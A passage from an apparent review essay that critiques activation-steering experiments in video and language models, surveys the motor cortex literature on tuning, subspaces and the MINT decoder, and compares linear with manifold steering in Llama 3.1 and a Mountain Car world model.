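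Before any steering, the decoded directions were on average 82.9 degrees from the target, so steering with a single probe had almost no effect. But the procedure forces the steering probe to read 90 degrees, so an error above 80 degrees must have been measured with a different probe. For the same reason, an error below 0.5 degrees would be expected if the steering probes were also used for scoring. In a stricter test, the researchers built the steering from 240 videos and scored it with a separate probe fitted to 103 others. Using between one and five steering probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, and using 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

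This shows that the edits generalize to another probe, but not that direction needs dozens of dimensions to steer. Suppose a network stores the same number in 20 coordinates and a probe averages them. Changing one coordinate by the intended amount moves the probe's output by only a twentieth of that amount, so getting the full change this way requires editing all 20. But a single steering vector that adds the same amount to every coordinate also produces the full change.

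An equivalent vector exists for the ball. Let μ(θ) be the average activation for direction θ. Adding μ(90°) − μ(0°) to an activation that a linear probe reads as 0° must change the reading to 90° if the probe reads these averages correctly, because adding a given vector changes a linear probe's output by the same amount at any activation. A ball that starts in another direction needs a different vector, as on any circle, but all of these vectors lie within the seven dimensions that hold the eight averages. Gurnee and colleagues changed the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku with differences of this kind. Joseph and colleagues instead steered along probe weights and the ring of tuned units. A probe's weights often steer poorly even when the probe is accurate.

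A more basic limitation is that the researchers edited layer 8 and read the result with a linear probe at the same layer. They did not check whether later layers responded, or whether V-JEPA 2 then predicted a different path for the ball. A vector could move the probe's output exactly as intended without affecting the model's predictions, or barely move it and still change them a good deal. The experiment therefore provides evidence about what linear probes can read, but almost none about how hard the model is to control. The abstract of the July 2026 version by Joseph and colleagues is more exact, describing the result as a change in "the decoded direction".

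*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result in a related model, the 12-layer encoder VideoMAE-base. Alam steered the model's judgement of physical plausibility with a single concept activation vector, which is the weight vector of a linear probe, scaled to length 1. Alam fitted the probe at layer 5 to distinguish possible from impossible scenes, and it was right 70 percent of the time. Adding five times the vector to every patch made the probe classify all 72 test videos as impossible, and subtracting the same amount made it classify all of them as possible.

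Alam tested the steering with the same probe that supplied the vector. Adding a linear probe's weights to its input always raises its score, whatever the network has learned, so success at layer 5 was guaranteed. Alam also reports that steering fails when the vector is added after layer 5, and concludes that the model represents plausibility in the earlier layers. But the probe reads layer 5, which changes at later layers cannot affect. The results from adding the vector before layer 5 are more informative, because the change passed through up to five layers of the network and still altered the probe's output. However, without random vectors for comparison, it is hard to say how much this effect depends on the choice of vector.

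So the disagreement between the two studies need not reflect a difference between plausibility and direction. If Joseph and colleagues had scored their single-probe edit with the same probe they used for steering, the error would have been close to zero.

### Steering with the model's own predictions as the judge

Models that output predictions allow a better test. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied IRIS, a model that learned to predict the next frames of Atari games. For Breakout, Zhang took the weights of probes for ball or paddle position and added them to the layer 5 activations. Larger additions changed IRIS's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. This measures only the size of the change, so it does not show that the predicted ball moved in the intended direction. Larger random vectors would probably also change the predictions more.

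Zhang also found that a linear probe could not recover the ball's horizontal position in Breakout from one late layer of DIAMOND, another model of the same games. The probe's R² was −0.27, which is worse than always guessing the average, while a small non-linear network reached 0.91. In Pong, a linear probe at the same layer reached 0.95, so whether a position is linearly readable can depend on the game as well as the model.

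Jain and Wu used repeated probe removal to find directions for object position in Wan 2.2, then deleted them and measured the error the model was trained to minimize. The error rose far more than when they deleted a random subspace of the same size, or other components scaled to account for the same variance. Wan 2.2 therefore relies on something in the position directions when it generates video, whether or not the number of directions is meaningful. The experiment does not show that changing the model's activations along these directions would move the object.

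*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studied three small models that predict the next eight positions of objects from their positions and velocities rather than from video. Removing a single probe direction for contact made the predictions worse during collisions. Removing one for hidden objects also made predictions worse while an object was out of sight, but comparisons with other deletions gave mixed results, so that effect may not be specific to the direction removed.

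Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with Walrus, a transformer trained on simulations of physical systems such as fluids. They report that changing Walrus's activations along a few dimensions produces recognizable physical effects, and suggest that whether a model can be controlled through so few dimensions depends on its training data and objective.

That is possible, but Walrus and V-JEPA 2 differ in other ways too. A physical phenomenon that is either present or absent might need only one vector, while a direction of motion needs at least two dimensions because it is circular. That could explain a difference between one dimension and two, but not between one and forty. The removal count also gives 16 to 31 dimensions for speed, which isn't circular, and about 20 for a label with two values, so it doesn't support this explanation either.

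To isolate the effect of the training data, researchers would have to train the same architecture on simulations and on natural video, then steer the same quantity in both models and judge the results the same way. A simpler experiment would test whether direction in V-JEPA 2 is as hard to steer as Joseph and colleagues suggest. V-JEPA 2 was trained together with a second network that predicts the activations of hidden or future patches. Researchers could add μ(90°) − μ(0°) to the layer 8 activations for a video of a ball moving at 0 degrees, then check whether the second network predicts the ball further along the 90-degree path than when they add random vectors of the same length.

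## Recordings from the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have studied how a controller represents movement for much longer than AI researchers have. The controller they study is the primary motor cortex, a strip of the brain that drives the muscles through the spinal cord. Fritsch and Hitzig located it in the 1870s by electrically stimulating the brain's surface and watching which movements followed. Experimenters have since recorded its neurons while monkeys reached, pedalled, pushed and grasped. The early results suggested a flat and simple code, but later recordings have made that view harder to defend.

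### Preferred directions and the population vector

In the 1980s Georgopoulos and colleagues trained a rhesus monkey to move a handle from a central light to one of eight lights around it. As *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* recounts, about 75 percent of the motor cortex cells that were active during these movements changed their firing rate in an orderly way with direction. Each fired most for a preferred direction and less for directions further away. Wang, Chen and Cui (2022), in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, give the standard description, known as cosine tuning:

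firing rate = b + a·cos(θ − PD),

where θ is the direction of movement, PD the preferred direction, b the baseline rate and a the depth of the tuning.

The population vector combines many such neurons into one estimate. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, whose length is its firing rate minus its baseline, and the estimate is the sum of the arrows. Suppose four neurons have a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a depth of 10, and the monkey moves its hand at 30 degrees:

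| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Rate minus baseline | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25.0 | 5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |

The arrows add up to (17.3, 10.0), which points at 30 degrees. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) describes how to repeat the sum at every moment and chain the resulting arrows together to trace the hand's predicted path.

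The population vector method needs preferred directions that cover the circle evenly. With three neurons that prefer 0, 45 and 90 degrees, a movement at 0 degrees produces a vector at 18 degrees. A fitted linear probe avoids this error because its weights don't have to match the preferred directions. The two methods are otherwise similar, since each coordinate of the population vector is also a weighted sum of firing rates. If every neuron had exact cosine tuning, the population's responses to different movement directions would lie on a flat circle.

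### Force or direction

A neuron's preferred direction isn't enough to determine what the neuron controls. When a monkey starts to reach, its hand moves towards the target, the force on the hand points roughly the same way, and particular muscles shorten. Suppose a neuron fires in proportion to how fast one muscle shortens. From a given posture, the muscle's shortening speed is the hand's speed times a constant times cos(θ − φ), where θ is the direction of the hand's movement and φ is the direction that shortens the muscle fastest. The neuron would show perfect cosine tuning to the hand's direction even though its firing depends on the muscle's shortening speed.

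*From the motor cortex to the movement and back again* explains directional tuning as a result of the geometry of the arm and the dynamics of its muscles. *Linking cortex and contraction* reviews models that describe the same firing rates as functions of muscle length, shortening speed, acceleration and force.

Experimenters tried to separate the candidates by changing one while holding another fixed. Monkeys that resisted a push without moving their arms showed similar directional tuning, according to *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex*, and changing the arm's posture altered the tuning. Both results favour force and muscles. But *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* reports that the same cells' preferred directions in a force task and a movement task agreed only to varying degrees, when they should have agreed more closely if the cells encoded force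 alone.

Kakei and colleagues had monkeys move the wrist while gripping a handle in three postures, so that different muscles produced the same movement. About half of the neurons kept the same preferred direction in every posture. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the motor cortex represents muscles and movements about equally. Cheney and Fetz found that even for cells with direct connections to the spinal neurons that drive muscles, the relationship to force depended on whether the monkey pushed against a fixed handle or moved against an elastic load.

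The firing patterns also change over time in ways that no list of movement parameters explains well. Many neurons become active before the movement starts, and some prefer one direction during preparation and the opposite one during execution. Shenoy and colleagues therefore proposed treating the motor cortex as a dynamical system, a machine whose current state largely determines its next one. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, write this as

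τ·dh/dt = f(h) + s,

where h is the state of the population, s its input from elsewhere, f a non-linear function and τ a time constant. On this view, some neurons may track the hand or a muscle while others only help produce the next state. The question then shifts from what each neuron encodes to what shape the activity of the whole population has.

### Subspaces shared between tasks

*Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) tested whether that shape stays the same when the task changes. The researchers recorded 45 to 91 units at a time from the hand area of three macaques. In one set of tasks, the monkeys pushed with the wrist against a fixed handle, moved the wrist freely or moved it against an elastic load. In the other set, they squeezed a tube or picked up a ball and dropped it. A single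 unit's activity in one task correlated only weakly with its activity in another, with an average correlation of 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks.

The populations were much more consistent across tasks. Gallego and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the flat 12-dimensional subspace that holds the most variance for each task, on average 73 percent. They compared these subspaces by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The first three averaged 8, 11 and 15 degrees, below the thresholds of 31, 39 and 45 degrees from surrogate data. One task's subspace captured 83 percent as much of another task's variance as the other task's own subspace did.

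The subspaces for muscle activity were much less alike, so similar muscle commands don't explain the overlap. Within the wrist tasks, patterns that were the same in every task accounted for about 60 percent of the neural variance. Two of these patterns, related to the target, predicted muscle activity about half as accurately as all 12 dimensions did.

This is the best evidence for a common set of directions in the motor cortex, but principal component analysis returns a flat subspace whatever the shape of the data. A curve that bends through 12 dimensions would produce the same result. The tasks were also closely related. Gallego and colleagues note that in mice, neural activity during reaching and activity during walking on a treadmill occupy perpendicular subspaces.

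*Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (2025) counted the dimensions needed to account for 90 percent of the variance in neural activity in two monkeys. A single task needed two to four dimensions in every area. All the tasks together needed about five in the primary motor cortex but eight in the premotor cortex. The premotor cortex, which is more involved in planning, may therefore represent tasks more separately.

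### Reaching, grasping and thirty joint angles

In this field, "linear" can also describe how activity changes over time. Activity has linear dynamics if its rate of change is a fixed matrix times its current state. A state that circles a point at constant speed is an example. Churchland and colleagues reported such rotations in the motor cortex even during single reaches, which are not circular movements. Lebedev and colleagues objected that the method finds rotations in any population whose neurons peak one after another. According to Wang and colleagues, later studies tended to support both sides: the rotations are partly a by-product, but a dynamical system still explains reaching better than tuning does.

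Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, tested whether the rotational pattern extends to the hand. A robot arm offered each of 35 objects to a monkey that kept its arm still, and the researchers analysed the activity before the hand touched the object. They fitted a matrix to predict the rate of change of the first ten principal components. Its predictions were far better for reaching, which they recorded in two other monkeys, than for grasping, where rotations were weak or absent.

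Grasping might still follow dynamics that are non-linear or use more dimensions. To allow for this, Suresh and colleagues cleaned up the recordings with LFADS, a neural network that infers a population's underlying dynamics. With 37 neurons, this raised the R² for decoding the hand's position during reaching from 0.57 to 0.93. For the joints of the grasping hand, R² improved very little and stayed below 0.5.

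Suresh and colleagues also measured tangling, which is high when nearly identical states lead to different next states. A system that generates its own patterns should have low tangling, because its state determines what comes next. During reaching, activity in the motor cortex was much less tangled than the arm's movements. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as the hand's movements, and about as tangled as activity in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. Perhaps grasping depends more on input from other brain areas. They could not rule out dynamics in many more dimensions than they could detect by recording about 50 neurons.

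Linear decoding can work even when the dynamics aren't linear. *Decoding hand kinematics from population responses in sensorimotor cortex during grasping* (Okorokova, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) describes a closely related experiment that used a Kalman filter to decode 22 joint angles in one monkey and 30 in another. The filter combines a linear estimate from the neurons with a linear prediction from the previous joint angles. The average R² was 0.52 with 44 motor cortex neurons in the first monkey and 0.43 with 36 in the second.

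Hand joints tend to move together, and seven or eight patterns accounted for 95 percent of the variance in posture. The filter could still decode the remaining, subtler movements better than chance. Joints with a wider range of motion had higher scores, as expected when the measure divides by the variance. Posture was easier to decode than velocity, whereas velocity is usually easier to decode for the arm.

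Okorokova and colleagues also tried several non-linear decoders, including neural networks, and gained very little. This would support a linear code if it held generally, but Temmar, Willsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating the benefits of artificial neural networks over linear approaches* that non-linear decoders have recently outperformed the best linear ones. With about 40 neurons and movements that last less than a second, a more flexible decoder may have too little data to detect a non-linear relationship.

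### A ring that tilts

In *Neural geometry from mixed sensorimotor selectivity for predictive sensorimotor control*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three macaques on an interception task that required them to combine two quantities. The monkeys had to touch a target that either stood still or circled the centre of a screen at 120 or 240 degrees per second, clockwise or anticlockwise. To hit a moving target, they had to aim at where it would be.

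Most neurons responded to both the direction of the reach and the motion of the target. Target motion could shift a neuron's preferred direction, change the depth of its tuning or raise its overall firing rate, and many neurons showed more than one of these effects. A cosine of reach direction alone explained about 34 percent of the variance in a neuron's firing, while a model with all three effects explained 55 percent.

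When the movement began, the population's states for each target speed formed a ring, ordered by reach direction, in the first three principal components. An ellipse fitted each ring with an R² of about 0.92. The rings shared a centre but tilted in proportion to the target's velocity, in opposite directions for clockwise and anticlockwise motion. The fitted lines relating tilt to velocity give a tilt of 35 to 67 degrees for a target moving at 240 degrees per second, depending on the monkey.

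Zhang and colleagues propose that the tilt lets target motion affect the third dimension without disturbing the movement command in the first two. Their decoding results complicate this, because a classifier trained to distinguish eight reach directions for one direction of target motion was right only 26 percent of the time for the other, when guessing would give 12.5 percent. A classifier trained on one target speed and tested on the other reached 50 percent.

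A simplified ring shows why opposite tilts are a problem. Suppose the activation is (cos θ, sin θ, v·sin θ), where θ is the reach direction and v is 1 for clockwise motion and −1 for anticlockwise. On clockwise trials, the second and third coordinates are equal, so a linear probe trained on these trials can read sin θ from their average. On anticlockwise trials, the two coordinates cancel and the same probe reads zero. A probe that uses only the second coordinate works in both cases, but it fits the clockwise data no better than the probe that averages.

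A linear probe can't read v from this activation either. If all reach directions are equally common, v is uncorrelated with all three coordinates, so the best R² is 0. Yet dividing the third coordinate by the second gives v exactly whenever sin θ isn't zero. The third coordinate is a product of two quantities, so the activation is not a sum of separate parts, one for each quantity. The real neurons also changed their overall firing rates with target motion, which makes v easier to read. Zhang and colleagues could classify the five target velocities with over 70 percent accuracy around the time of the signal to move, but a classifier trained on one reach direction did worse the further the tested direction was from it.

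These rings describe only part of the activity. The three components in which they appear hold about 35 percent of the variance.

### From flat subspaces to curved manifolds

One test for curvature compares straight-line distances between states with distances along the manifold. On a flat sheet without gaps, the two would always agree. In recordings from monkeys reaching from a centre to surrounding targets, *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* finds that they agree for neighbouring states but diverge steadily as the states get further apart.

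In *Nonlinear manifolds underlie neural population activity during behaviour* (2022), Fortunato, Bennasar-Vázquez and colleagues found that a curved manifold captures motor cortex activity better than a flat one, even in simple reaching. Several of them had also worked on the 2018 study of flat subspaces. In mice that grasped and pulled, the manifold was more curved in the striatum, a deeper brain region, than in the motor cortex. In artificial networks trained on the reaching task, the manifold became more curved as the researchers added recurrent connections, which feed a network's activity back into itself.

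They also recorded from people who attempted to write by hand. Drawing lines in 16 directions produced a more curved manifold than drawing them in one direction, and writing the whole alphabet produced a more curved one than writing a few similar letters. This may be because more complex tasks recruit more complex activity, or because the simple tasks covered only a short, nearly flat stretch of an equally curved code.

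A recording at one instant can also miss a quantity that is encoded in how the activity changes over time. *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently* (2024) concludes that the direction of an arm movement determines the path that the population's activity takes, while its speed determines how fast the activity moves along that path. If two movements at different speeds pass through exactly the same states, a probe needs activity from at least two moments to tell them apart.

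### Trajectories instead of dimensions

In *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2025) contrast two views of motor cortex activity. In the traditional view, activity lies on a low-dimensional manifold that is flat enough to treat as a subspace, and some directions in it reliably correlate with variables such as hand velocity. In the view they favour, activity can span dozens or hundreds of dimensions but reaches very few of the possible states. It follows narrow paths, different tasks may use different regions, and no direction correlates with velocity in every region.

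Much of the evidence comes from a monkey that turned a hand pedal forwards and backwards. Its neural activity traced a loop for each direction. In a two-dimensional plot the loops appear to cross, but a third dimension separates them at those points. The centre of each loop stays empty, even when the monkey rests, so a point halfway between two common neural states may be a state that never occurs.

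Nearly the same movement can also accompany very different neural activity. Perkins and colleagues divided all distances by their average. When the pedal's position and speed at two moments were almost identical (less than 0.1 apart), the neural states were from 0.02 to 1.46 apart. But moments with very different movements always had clearly different neural states, so a decoder can work if it can map distant states to the same movement.

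The same distances are relevant to the old dispute over force and direction. Perkins and colleagues repeatedly picked two pairs of moments and compared which pair was further apart in neural activity, in muscle activity and in the pedal's motion. The result for neural activity matched the result for the pedal's motion 67 percent of the time and the result for muscle activity 79 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and two halves of the same neural data agreed 99.7 percent of the time. Motor cortex activity is thus closer in shape to muscle activity than to the movement, but differs from both.

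Their decoder, MINT (Mesh of Idealized Neural Trajectories), builds on this picture. Training consists mostly of averaging repeated movements to make a library of neural trajectories, each paired moment by moment with what the arm was doing. Decoding then works as follows:

1. For every stored state, MINT calculates how probable the latest spikes would be if the brain were in that state and had followed the stored path to it. Suppose one state predicts 1 spike from a neuron in a 20-millisecond window and another predicts 2. If the neuron fires 3 times, the probability is 6 percent under the first and 18 percent under the second. Adding the logarithms of such probabilities over all neurons and recent windows gives each state a score.
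2. It takes the state with the best score, and the best one from any other trajectory.
3. It searches the straight line between these two states for the point that makes the spikes most probable.
4. It mixes the two stored movements in the same proportion.

For example, suppose the two candidates come from reaches at 0 and 45 degrees, both at 50 centimetres per second, and the best point lies 40 percent of the way from the first to the second. The decoded movement then has a direction of 18 degrees and a speed of 46 centimetres per second. Interpolating along a straight line lowers the speed only slightly between neighbouring reaches, but the same mixture of two opposite reaches would have a speed of only 10 centimetres per second. In practice, most decoded states stayed close to stored ones.

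### How the decoders compare

Perkins and colleagues compared MINT with two linear methods and two neural networks on four sets of monkey recordings: pedalling, reaching through mazes, reaching to random targets, and reaching with occasional bumps to the arm. The last set came from the somatosensory cortex. One linear method was the Kalman filter and the other the Wiener filter, which is a linear probe applied to recent spike counts. Averaged over the four sets, the scores for velocity were:

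| Decoder | R² for velocity |
|---|---|
| MINT | 0.841 |
| Feedforward neural network | 0.837 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.830 |
| Wiener filter | 0.719 |
| Kalman filter | 0.630 |

The decoders also predicted other variables, such as position, force and muscle length, for a total of 15 groups of variables. MINT beat the linear methods on all 15 and scored best of all the decoders on 11. It did noticeably worse than the neural networks only on velocity during reaches to random targets, where there were no repeated movements to average.

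The gap between the linear methods and the other three is good evidence that a non-linear readout works better. It is weaker evidence for the geometry that Perkins and colleagues propose, because the neural networks score almost as well without assuming that geometry. MINT also models spikes realistically and keeps track of how each state came about, which could improve its performance whatever the geometry. To separate these factors, the researchers kept MINT's estimates of the neural state but used a linear map to read movement from them. Performance fell, so the non-linear mapping does contribute.

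None of the four datasets involved grasping. MINT relies on low tangling, which Suresh and colleagues did not find in grasping, so it may have less of an advantage there.

Perkins and colleagues then tested whether decoders carry over to new movements by training them on forward pedalling and testing them on backward pedalling, and vice versa. Every method failed, with most R² values near zero or negative. The two directions involve the same range of hand velocities, but their neural trajectories lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

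In another test, a monkey pushed on a fixed handle without moving its arm, so force was the only relevant variable. MINT and the Wiener filter were trained on slow and fast ramps that covered every level of force in the task. Both decoded a slow wave of force, with one cycle every four seconds, almost as well as if they had trained on all the patterns, but they did badly on a wave with three cycles per second. Covering the full range of a quantity was therefore not enough, since the same force can belong to different trajectories. MINT provides some warning of this problem, because the observed spikes become improbable under every state it can reach.

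These failures can be reconciled with the subspaces that Gallego and colleagues found to be shared across tasks. Their wrist tasks had similarly arranged targets, and tasks can share a subspace without sharing a readout. In the interception task, for example, all the tilted rings fit into the same three dimensions, but a linear probe that works on one ring can fail on another.

### Why a linear readout can work on a curved code

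Wang and colleagues list reasons why linear decoders do well even though single neurons behave irregularly. When there are many neurons and their preferred directions are evenly spread, individual deviations from cosine tuning tend to cancel. Neurons that respond to combinations of variables also spread the activity over many dimensions, so a weighted sum can recover more functions of those variables.

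A third reason is that muscles may respond to something close to a weighted sum of the activity. During preparation, for example, neurons are very active but the arm stays still. According to Almani and colleagues, this activity lies in output-null dimensions, directions in which changes cancel out before they reach the muscles. The trajectory can curve through these dimensions without affecting the output, so a linear decoder that ignores them can still be accurate.

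Perkins and colleagues simulated a network of 1,200 spiking neurons that produced the activity of a shoulder muscle during reaching and pedalling. The network's output was by construction a weighted sum of its spikes. A linear decoder fitted to all the neurons reached an R² of 0.982, although the direction it used accounted for only about 2 percent of the variance in the network's activity. The network's activity occupied perpendicular dimensions in the two tasks, and very different network states could produce the same muscle activity.

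With only 60 neurons, 5 percent of the total, the linear decoder's R² fell to 0.773, while MINT's barely changed, from 0.968 to 0.967. Activity along the output direction is weak, and so few neurons are not enough to recover it accurately. The rest of the activity is much stronger and still indicates where the network is on its trajectory, from which MINT can look up the output. A non-linear decoder can therefore be more accurate even when the true readout is linear, so comparing decoders does not reveal how cortical activity drives the muscles.

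### From cortex to artificial networks

That simulation also shows why results from brains don't transfer directly to artificial networks. An electrode array samples perhaps a hundred noisy neurons out of many millions, while researchers can read every activation in an artificial network exactly. When all 1,200 simulated neurons were available, the linear decoder did slightly better than MINT. Some of MINT's advantage in monkeys may come from working better when neurons are missing, a problem that researchers probing a robot policy don't have.

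The importance of trajectories may not transfer to robot policies either. Low tangling is useful to a system that has to generate movement from its own changing state. A policy that computes a whole action chunk from one set of camera images and joint readings needs it less. Recurrent networks are a closer match to the motor cortex, and neuroscientists use them to test which features of the recordings follow from the task. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 such networks on the interception task. On average, 41 percent of their units shifted preferred direction with target motion, 47 percent changed the depth of their tuning and 58 percent changed their overall rate, and many did more than one of these. In one of the monkeys, the figures were 74, 46 and 49 percent. So training on a task can produce mixed tuning without any biology, though this doesn't show that a robot policy with a different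 design and different training data would develop it.

The long dispute over force and direction in the motor cortex is a warning about method for research on video models. The direction-tuned units in these models follow the same cosine tuning curve as Georgopoulos's neurons, and in the cortex that curve was compatible with direction, force and muscle length. Researchers could separate these variables only by changing the task, and even then no single variable fitted the data.

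Most of these recordings are also correlational, but brain–computer interfaces, which let an animal move a cursor with its neural activity alone, provide some causal evidence. Gallego and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed how the cursor responded to neural activity. Monkeys adapted much more easily when the new rule required new combinations of their existing activity patterns than when it required patterns outside the usual subspace. In other such experiments cited by Perkins and colleagues, monkeys could not produce trajectories that ran against the usual flow, even when encouraged to. The brain's own connections thus keep its activity close to its usual states. By contrast, an engineer who edits the activations of an artificial network can put it into a state that its own computation would never produce.

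## Intervention experiments: moving in a straight line or along the curve

Linear steering moves a network's activations along a straight line, whereas manifold steering moves them along a curve or surface fitted to the network's own activations, so that the intermediate points resemble states the network produces without intervention. Modell steered release dates along such a curve but did not test a straight line. Several later studies, from 2026, compare the two methods.

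### Steering along a spline

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the most detailed comparison. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. Manifold steering then works as follows:

1. Record the activation at the last token of every prompt, at layer 28 of 32, and average the activations of all prompts with the same answer. Wednesday's average, for example, covers two days after Monday and three days after Sunday.
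2. Reduce the averages to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis and fit a cubic spline through them in order. A cubic spline is a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces. It closes into a loop for weekdays and months and stays open for letters and ages.
3. Choose a start and a target, such as Monday and Thursday, and mark 50 steps along the spline between them.
4. For each step, run the model on a prompt, replace its activation with the point on the spline, and let the remaining layers compute the answer.

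The straight and curved paths are

h(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁ and h(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁),

where t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the start and the target, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the spline, and s turns a position into an activation.

On the curved path, the model's answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between values that aren't neighbours. Near the middle, the model sometimes put more probability on unrelated words than on any single value.

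A jump like this can occur even if the days don't form a circle. A language model gives every possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. Suppose Monday's score falls steadily from 10 to 0 along the path, Thursday's rises from 0 to 10, and all other scores stay low. Between 40 and 60 percent of the way along, Thursday's probability rises from 12 to 88 percent. The jump shows that Tuesday and Wednesday don't lie on a line between Monday and Thursday, but it would look much the same if each day had its own direction.

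To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues also averaged the model's output probabilities for each answer and fitted a spline through those averages. The distance between two distributions p and q is −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if they are identical. The score for a path adds up, over its 50 steps, the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the output curve:

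| Task | Along the curve | Straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

On average, the score is about 2.8 times lower along the curve than along the straight path. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from one that is certain of Monday, so the straight path's total for weekdays over 50 steps is equivalent to fewer than three such outputs. The straight path does much worse for ages, averaging 0.27 per step.

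Besides following different paths, the two methods replaced different amounts of the activation. Linear steering replaced all of it, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This should make no difference for weekdays and letters, because those tasks have 49 and 48 prompts, so 64 dimensions are enough to hold every difference between their activations, and the remainder is the same for all of them. The ratios for months and ages are similar to those for weekdays and letters, so the unequal edits probably explain little of the result.

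A more important gap is that the spline isn't compared with a path of straight segments from each day's average to the next. The spline passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it isn't surprising that the model gives those answers there. The straight segments would pass through the same points, so the comparison would show whether the curve between neighbouring values matters, or whether it is enough to pass through the averages.

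The choice of path matters only for partial changes. An engineer can turn Monday into Thursday by replacing one average activation with the other, and the straight and curved paths both end at the same point. But raising an age by a few years, using a vector computed from much younger and much older people, leaves the activation somewhere in the middle of the straight path, where the outputs are least natural.

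### Grids and degrees of certainty

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to two dimensions with a grid that existed only in the prompt. They assigned arbitrary words to the 25 points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. Given enough of the walk, the model predicts words next to the current one on the grid. They fitted a smooth sheet to the average activations for the 25 points. Moving the activations along this sheet could shift the predicted position up and down without shifting it sideways, and the reverse. Moving them in a straight line again made the predicted position jump. The words are not arranged in this grid in ordinary text, so the model must have formed the sheet while reading the prompt.

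A single circle can also leave out a second variable, such as the model's certainty. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped weekday questions by the number of days added, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles formed a curved cylinder. The model was less certain of its answers when the number was larger. Steering around one circle kept the days in order and certainty at that circle's level. Position around the cylinder therefore controls the day, and position along its length affects certainty.

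### From outputs back to activations

If the shape of the activations determines the shape of the behaviour, it should also be possible to recover the shape of the activations from the behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues first compared distances, and found that distance along the output curve correlated at 0.999 with distance along the activation curve for both letters and ages. Its correlation with straight-line distance between activations was only 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

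The high correlation is almost guaranteed, because both splines pass through the letters in alphabetical order and distance along either one grows roughly with the number of letters passed. It would be high even if A were no closer to B than to Q in activation space. The low correlations for straight-line distance are more informative, because they rule out a code in which the values are spread along a line.

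The reverse intervention is a better test. The researchers chose 20 points on the output curve between two answers and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line and adjusted a flexible path with 10 control points. They then measured how closely the result followed the activation curve, using a version of R² in which 1 means that every point lies on it:

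| Task | Path found from outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In every task, the search moved away from the straight line and towards the curve, although in the task involving ages it closed less than half of the remaining gap to a perfect score. This is good evidence that natural outputs are easier to reach from activations near the curve.

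But the researchers helped the search by restricting it to the 32 dimensions in which natural activations vary most. For every task except weekdays, they also added a small penalty on unusual vector lengths to keep the search from drifting towards what they call a "high-norm shortcut". So although the network's own activations lie on the curve, the last few layers can also produce natural outputs from activations away from it.

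### A car on a hill

The experiment closest to physical control uses Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The car's position ranges from −1.2, at a wall on the left, to 0.6 on the right. At each moment, the controller can push the car left, push it right or do nothing.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small world model, a network that predicts the next camera image. An encoder turns each image into an activation of 64 numbers. A recurrent network combines this activation with the chosen action and its memory of earlier frames, and a decoder predicts the change from the current image to the next. They recorded activations during 100 runs in which simple, partly random policies drove the car over much of the valley. They then divided the car's position into 100 narrow ranges, averaged the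 activations within each range, and fitted a smooth spline through the averages.

Linear probes predicted the car's position from the activations with an R² of about 0.95 and its velocity with an R² of about 0.90. Yet the activations for position form a winding curve that nearly closes. The activations for the left wall and for a point near the goal (position about 0.4) are close together, although these positions are at opposite ends of the track. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that this is because both scenes look distinctive.

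They then steered the activation from position −0.4, near the bottom of the valley, to 0.4 in 20 steps and looked at the frames the decoder produced. The car moved smoothly up the hill when they followed the curve, but when they followed the straight line, it blurred or seemed to be in more than one place, then jumped to its destination. A robot with this kind of internal state would represent an object as partly in one place and partly in another.

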